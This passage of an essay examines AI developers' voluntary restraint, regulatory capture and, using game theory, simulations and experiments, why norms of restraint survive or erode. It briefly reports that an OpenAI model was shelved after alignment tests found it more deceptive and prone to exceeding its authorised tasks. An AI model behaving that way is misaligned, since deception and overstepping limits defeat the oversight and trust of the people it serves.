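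In September Amodei published an essay calling on leading developers to slow down. He offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). No law required either company to do this.

Altman could match the offer so quickly partly because letting evaluators in is a far smaller concession than stopping work. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully kept even this promise, giving evaluators less than the full access they described in order to protect trade secrets.

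David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the two companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. If they would slow down only in exchange for their preferred rules, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's columnist gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline. Large companies can afford audits much more easily than small ones, so the leading AI developers might welcome rules that kept challengers out.

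Sacks thought the companies already had good commercial reasons to be careful. They face lawsuits if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, noted that he wanted to discipline the industry through product liability instead of an approval system. Europe is moving further toward product liability, with strict liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026.

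This commercial explanation fits OpenAI's next decision as well as a norm does. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

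No regulator had ordered this, and OpenAI explained it by appealing to its own standards, as a company would if it thought others expected it to have some. But a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set the company back perhaps a month. The decision was still an act of restraint, and it is stronger evidence than a framework, but it does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that would sell well.

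### Anthropic's delay and the November proposals

On 30 November, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

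Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics can reply that Anthropic was moving much faster than before. Weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had reported that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via WPXI).

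Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month, and the price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the same essay described how the company was replacing outside software with its own, which pushed down the shares of several software firms.

The delay weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. It also supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without having promised to. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a serious sacrifice to pause for an extended period. Six weeks is probably too short to settle the question.

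In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a major model or using it internally, and publish reports of serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. After a large advance, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version of this wait.

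Under Amodei's last principle, the authorities could stop the training or release of any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. This is close to the 2023 pledge, except that a regulator would enforce it on every leading developer. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it objected only to stopping alone. Asking for such a law also requires much less sacrifice than keeping the pledge did, especially when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had found Washington in no hurry to act.

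Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture as well. Some of its details make that charge harder to defend than it was in September. Amodei would exempt small developers, let states pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every regulation. Anthropic had also now slowed down without permission, which is what Sacks had asked it to do. But his objection does not depend entirely on Amodei's motives, because even a sincere proposal can protect the companies that already lead. These rules would burden a challenger most just as it caught up.

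The administration has preferred promises to legislation. On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Amodei, the accord encourages steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. On 3 December the White House set dates for some of the commitments, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

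The accord puts more pressure on the companies than the Seoul commitments did, because a missing auditor is easier to notice than a weak framework, and because a president who can award or withhold federal contracts is paying attention. It is still an expectation and not a law, and a later administration could lose interest in it. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

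## When free-riding destroys a norm

A company that delays an AI model bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share any safety benefit. This free-riding can end restraint, but some norms have lasted for decades despite free-riders outside them. A simple game with numbers helps explain the difference.

### Ten actors

Ten actors each decide whether to hold back from something dangerous. An actor that holds back gives up 5, and each of the ten, itself included, gains 2.

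| Number holding back | Each restrainer gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

In this ten-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an actor that gives up restraint saves 5 and loses only 2, so it comes out 3 ahead whatever the others do. If all ten hold back, each gets 15, but a lone defector gets 18. All ten can work this out, and if they all defect, each gets 0.

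A group can still gain from restraint when some actors refuse to join. Two restrainers lose 1 each, but three gain 1 each even if the other seven contribute nothing. Thomas Schelling drew attention to this minimum coalition, the smallest group whose members do better if they all show restraint than if nobody does. The three may resent that the seven outsiders get 6 each, but they would be worse off if they all stopped in protest.

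Each member of the minimum coalition of three has a reason to stay. If one leaves, the other two are losing money and will probably stop too, so the one who left gets 0 instead of 1. In a coalition of four, each member gets 3, but one who leaves can expect 6, because the remaining three still gain and may well carry on. Larger coalitions do more good, but their members have more reason to think that the others will continue without them.

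A penalty can remove the temptation if the expected loss, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 3. A penalty of 10 does not deter an actor that expects to get caught a quarter of the time, because the expected loss is only 2.5. If the chance of detection rises to 40 per cent, the expected loss is 4 and the same penalty is enough. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for harsher punishment.

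### Repetition and detection

Governments and companies usually face the same choice repeatedly, so they can respond to a breach. Suppose each of the ten holds back until it detects a defector, then never holds back again. The defector gets 18 a round until the others find out, and nothing after that.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the defector cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, *d*, the value today of one unit received next round. Let *T* be the number of rounds the defector can cheat before the others react. Permanent restraint is worth 15/(1 − *d*), while cheating is worth 18(1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if 15 ≥ 18(1 − *d*ᵀ), which simplifies to *d*ᵀ ≥ 1/6.

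With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint holds only if the others detect cheating within eight rounds. At 0.9 they have 17 rounds, but at 0.5 they have only two. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or a company that expects one breakthrough to settle the competition, has a low discount factor, so even quick detection may come too late.

The threat of total collapse is hard to believe, however. After one actor defects, the other nine still get 13 each by carrying on, and they would have to give that up to punish the tenth. The threat also means that a single mistake could end restraint. If each round brought a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, restraint would last 20 rounds on average even if nobody ever cheated. Disputed evidence like the small seismic events in China in 2020 would be enough to end it.

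A shorter response can work better. If the others detect a breach at once and suspend their restraint for one round, the cheater gains 3 now and loses 15 next round. At a discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 12 today. The group then needs a way to agree that the suspension is over, or each side may treat the other's punishment as a new breach.

All this assumes that the actors can detect breaches, and many arms control agreements include no means of doing so. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database. It sorted them into four levels of oversight, from strongest to weakest: an independent body can check what states do, states report on themselves, states can only raise concerns with one another, or there is no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had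 no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and describe what the agreements provide for, not how well states obeyed them. A heading in the article refers to 40 per cent of regulated weapons, but the researchers counted agreements, so a minor regional pact weighs as much as a global ban. An agreement may need no inspectors if everyone would notice a breach or its members have little wish to break it. Journalists, campaigners and foreign intelligence services can detect violations without a treaty mandate.

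Wan and colleagues claim that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement. Their own examples don't establish this. Inspections did not save the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which ended in 2019, or New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and expired in February 2026. To learn whether oversight improves compliance, researchers would have to record breaches of each agreement as well as whether it survived. They would also have to account for governments insisting on inspections mainly when they expect cheating, which could make inspected treaties look worse than they are.

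### Willing partners and races

The game changes if the actors don't want to free-ride. Suppose each values doing its share at 4, provided at least six of the other nine do theirs. This is a simple version of Bicchieri's conditional preference. Restraint is then 1 better than defection if at least six others do their share, but still 3 worse if fewer do.

The actors here need no penalty if they trust one another. Each will hold back if it is more than 75 per cent sure that enough others will, because a three-in-four chance of gaining 1 balances a one-in-four chance of losing 3. The norm can survive three defectors, because each of the seven restrainers still sees six others holding back. A fourth defector leaves each remaining restrainer with only five, which is too few, and restraint collapses all at once. The norm may therefore look healthy until shortly before it fails, and the most useful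 thing an inspector can do is reassure people that most others are complying.

Falling behind may also be a loss in itself, as it is for armies or for companies competing for a market. If a restrainer loses 1 for every rival that goes ahead, each member of a coalition of three would gain 1 from restraint but lose 7 because seven rivals go ahead. The minimum coalition then rises from three to six.

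If the gain from getting ahead is large enough, the minimum coalition must include everyone. Suppose that a restrainer loses 14 as soon as any rival goes ahead. If one of the ten actors defects, the other nine each get 13 − 14 = −1, which is less than they would have got if nobody had held back. Even an actor that values doing its share at 4 needs to be about 93 per cent sure that no other actor will defect before it is better off holding back. It may give up restraint because it fears that another actor will defect, even if it has no wish to exploit the others.

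Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Whether the reason is good depends on the size of the loss, which a company in a race is badly placed to judge. If the company exaggerates the loss, it gives itself an excuse to continue and makes rivals who hear the exaggeration more afraid.

### Who punishes the cheats

Players in this game can impose penalties without losing anything, but real actors can't. A government that imposes sanctions loses trade, and a scientist who reports a colleague may lose a friend. Everyone benefits if the punishment works, so each actor would prefer to leave it to someone else, which is another form of free-riding.

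In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer simulations to test whether a metanorm, a rule of punishing people who fail to punish, could solve this problem. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulations and describe them in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each simulation had 20 agents. When an agent defected, it gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. Each of the others also had some chance of seeing the defection. An agent that punished a defector lost 2 points, and the defector lost 9.

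Every agent had two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defected if its boldness was greater than the chance that another agent would see it defect. Its vengefulness was the probability that it would punish a defection it saw. After four rounds, agents that had done much better than average left two copies of themselves, those that had done much worse left none, and the rest left one. Small random changes kept introducing new strategies.

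Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse, because vengeful agents lowered their own payoffs by punishing defectors and so did worse than agents that left punishment to others. He then added the metanorm, under which agents also punished anyone they saw ignoring a defection, with the same payoff losses as for punishing defectors. With the metanorm, the norm became established in all five runs.

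Galan and Izquierdo had far more computing power and ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm nearly always collapses without the metanorm. With the metanorm, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

A norm's success can weaken its enforcement, because punishers have little left to punish. Very timid agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it is also unlikely to get caught, so forgiving agents do slightly better than vengeful ones. When there are no defections, vengefulness doesn't affect an agent's score and can drift downwards by chance. By the time a bold agent appears, there may be too few punishers left to stop it.

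The metanorm's success also depended on extreme penalties. In a single round, an agent could gain at most 3 by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the costs of enforcing the metanorm by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider these smaller costs more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness. The norm also collapsed quickly under some equally plausible rules for choosing which agents leave copies.

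Their strangest result was that the norm held in almost every run when they raised the reward for defection from 3 to 10. The greater temptation led to more visible defections, which kept agents punishing. This result depends on agents punishing non-punishers as readily as defectors, so it is not a reason to make cheating more attractive. But it suggests that when a norm has gone untested for a long time, people may have stopped being willing to enforce it without anyone noticing.

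Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results and found that the two kinds of punishment did not have to be linked. The disagreement between replications is a reason to treat all these simulations as ways of finding possible mechanisms. We can't use them to predict how long a norm among governments will last, because nobody knows how many years a simulated generation represents or what the real penalties are.

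### Experiments on punishment

People are much more willing to punish than these agents were. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put some into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every group member, including the giver, so contributing it cost the giver 0.6 while the group received 1.6 in total.

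The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth and also reduced the punisher's own earnings. Everyone was anonymous. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round and so had almost no chance of benefiting if a cheat they punished contributed more later.

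| | Changing groups | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Last round without punishment | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Last round with punishment | 12.3 | 18.2 |

Students punished each other even though it cost them tokens, which someone who cared only about money would never do. They mostly punished people who had given less than the rest of the group. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received about seven punishment points, enough to lose most of that round's earnings. When members of fixed groups were punished for giving less than their full 20 tokens, they gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time. By the last round, 82.5 per cent of fixed-group members were contributing all 20 tokens.

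Anger seems to explain much of why people punish free-riders. Fehr and Gächter described a free-rider to another 33 people and asked how angry they would feel on meeting him. The median answer was 6 out of 7 if the others had contributed generously. Such anger makes the threat of punishment believable even when carrying it out is against the punisher's interest.

In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Punishing groups with fixed membership had overtaken them by the fourth round, but those with changing membership took until the ninth. A norm that depends on punishment may therefore seem to do more harm than good in its early years, before the threat of punishment alone is enough to keep people cooperating.

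Without punishment, contributions fell even though many students were willing to cooperate. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute such declines to people who base their contributions on what others give, but give slightly less. If everybody gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls to about 3 after five rounds, even if nobody in the group is a determined free-rider.

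Punishment is harder for states than for these students. The students saw exactly what everyone contributed and punished anonymously, while a government that imposes sanctions on a nuclear power has to consider how that power will retaliate. Group size also matters. In pilot tests for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, most groups of five had no defectors and rarely punished anyone, while groups of ten nearly always had defectors. The researchers then set the penalties so low that no single member could deter a free-rider, and punishers had to act together. Similarly, one country's sanctions are often too weak to deter a large country.

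Punishment can also support bad norms, so people's willingness to enforce a standard doesn't prove that the standard is worth having. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures that punish breaches of sexual purity, and notes that the losses from punishing sometimes outweigh the gains from cooperation.

### Tipping

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the software paired participants, showed them a picture of a face and paid them if they both typed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to always use a different name, and varied their share of the group from about 15 to 35 per cent.

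Minorities below about a quarter of the group failed to change the name, but most of the group switched when the minority was that size or larger. A small change in the minority's size can therefore determine whether it succeeds. This threshold resembles the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink placed at a third of states.

The experiment tested convention rather than free-riding, because participants earned the same whichever name they agreed on and gave up nothing by switching. A quarter of the players would have much less influence in the ten-actor game, because each additional actor who holds back has to pay 5. The result applies better to the actors who want to hold back if others do. A committed minority that has abandoned a norm might also lead the rest to abandon it. Few governments are as committed as the experiment's minority, whom the researchers had instructed never to give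 in.

### Disputes over validity and application

A norm can also weaken when nobody is secretly taking advantage of it. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) expect a norm to weaken when people disagree about whether it should bind anyone (a dispute over validity). Like García Iommi, they think that arguing about whether an accepted norm covers a case (a dispute over application) can strengthen it.

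Their example of a dispute over application is the responsibility to protect. Governments agreed in 2005 that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should act if it fails. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, said that the principle should apply, but other governments disagreed. Hardly anyone rejected the principle itself, and the debate established that it does not cover natural disasters unless a government is itself responsible for massive harm.

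The International Whaling Commission agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped. At first, people argued about exceptions for scientific research and indigenous hunters. During the 1990s, whaling countries began to attack the ban itself. They said that it was a temporary measure to protect stocks, that some species had recovered, and that Western environmentalists had no right to decide what others ate. In 2006 they won a majority for a declaration against the moratorium, but not the three-quarters they needed to end it.

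Free-riding explains little of the conflict over whaling. People in the whaling countries were eating less whale meat, and Norway and Iceland together killed only 516 minke whales in 2012 under their objections to the ban. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the way campaigners and the United States enforced the ban. American threats of sanctions helped stop whaling in the 1980s, but continued threats and activists' attacks on whaling ships turned a minor industry into a matter of national principle. A penalty that deters a free-rider can therefore make matters worse if the target thinks the rule is unfair.

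When they wrote, the ban had lost support without any large rise in whaling. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also ended its Antarctic hunts, so its open rejection of the norm did not return whaling to its old scale.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares six cases. Four are recent: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute international crimes through the International Criminal Court. The other two are privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels, and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how they applied, as long as the dispute did not become permanent. In the recent cases, arguments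 shifted to whether the norm itself was valid when states thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the power of the challengers mattered more.

The finding is plausible, but six cases can't establish how often it holds. Part of it is also nearly true by definition, because if a norm's strength includes how widely people accept it, open attacks on its validity already count as weakness. It is more informative to ask whether such attacks lead to more breaches, and in the case of whaling they did so only slowly.

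The two kinds of dispute can also be hard to tell apart. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, warn that arguments about how a norm applies may hide a deeper challenge to it, or may be an attempt to weaken it gradually. For example, a government could claim a new exception every year without ever saying that it rejects the rule.

### Replacement and normalised deviance

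Some norms decline because others replace them. In 1856, most naval powers agreed to abolish privateering, which had been a respectable way to fight for centuries. The new standard treated the privateer's licence itself as improper. Lesch and colleagues point out that attacks on a norm's validity are an important way for better norms to replace worse ones, so erosion is not always a loss.

A rival norm needs supporters and usually an institution. The Nordic whaling countries and territories set up their own body for marine mammals, based on sustainable hunting instead of a ban. It did not replace the International Whaling Commission, and in the following years the whaling states put most of their effort into changing the commission from within.

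Normalisation of deviance is harder to notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the 1986 space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, which killed all seven crew members. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a drift in which people come to regard a breach of safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened.

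On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Engineers recorded this openly, but each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more confident that the damage was acceptable. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. By then, NASA in effect expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier someone would have had to prove it was safe.

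A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been better than one in three.

Unlike free-riders, who knowingly break a standard, the managers at NASA sincerely believed they were meeting theirs. Barkett and colleagues attribute such drift to pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, warnings that fail to reach the people in charge, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They argue that AI companies face all four, partly because the companies write and enforce many of their own limits. As the article acknowledges, its historical cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift can happen but not how often it does.

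Small steps alone are not enough to identify this kind of drift. In 1939 German orders took away the protection that the submarine rules gave to one group of merchant ships after another, but the officers who issued the orders knew what they were giving up. The signs below depend more on what people say about a departure than on how fast departures accumulate.

| Process | What those who depart from the norm say | Other signs |
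|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | They deny or hide the breach, and want others to keep complying | Breaches are most common where the gain is large and detection unlikely, and fall when monitoring improves |
| Dispute over application | The norm is right but does not cover this case | The argument produces a clearer rule, and people still condemn obvious breaches |
| Dispute over validity | The norm is wrong, unfair or no longer binding | They seek allies and change or leave the treaty, sometimes before breaches rise |
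| Replacement | A different standard is better | People begin to criticise those who follow the old norm |
| Normalised deviance | Nothing, or that the risk is within accepted limits | The written rule stays the same while waivers pile up, and newcomers are surprised by what is routine |

Several of these processes can operate at once. The five governments that withdrew from the mine ban feared an enemy that had not joined it, and Finland also appealed to a rival standard by promising to lay mines responsibly. Better inspections would do little to address that fear or the rival standard. They would help more where governments are willing to comply but suspect one another of cheating. Barkett and colleagues recommend countering normalised deviance by asking for new evidence of safety each time a more capable system appears, however well the previous ones performed.
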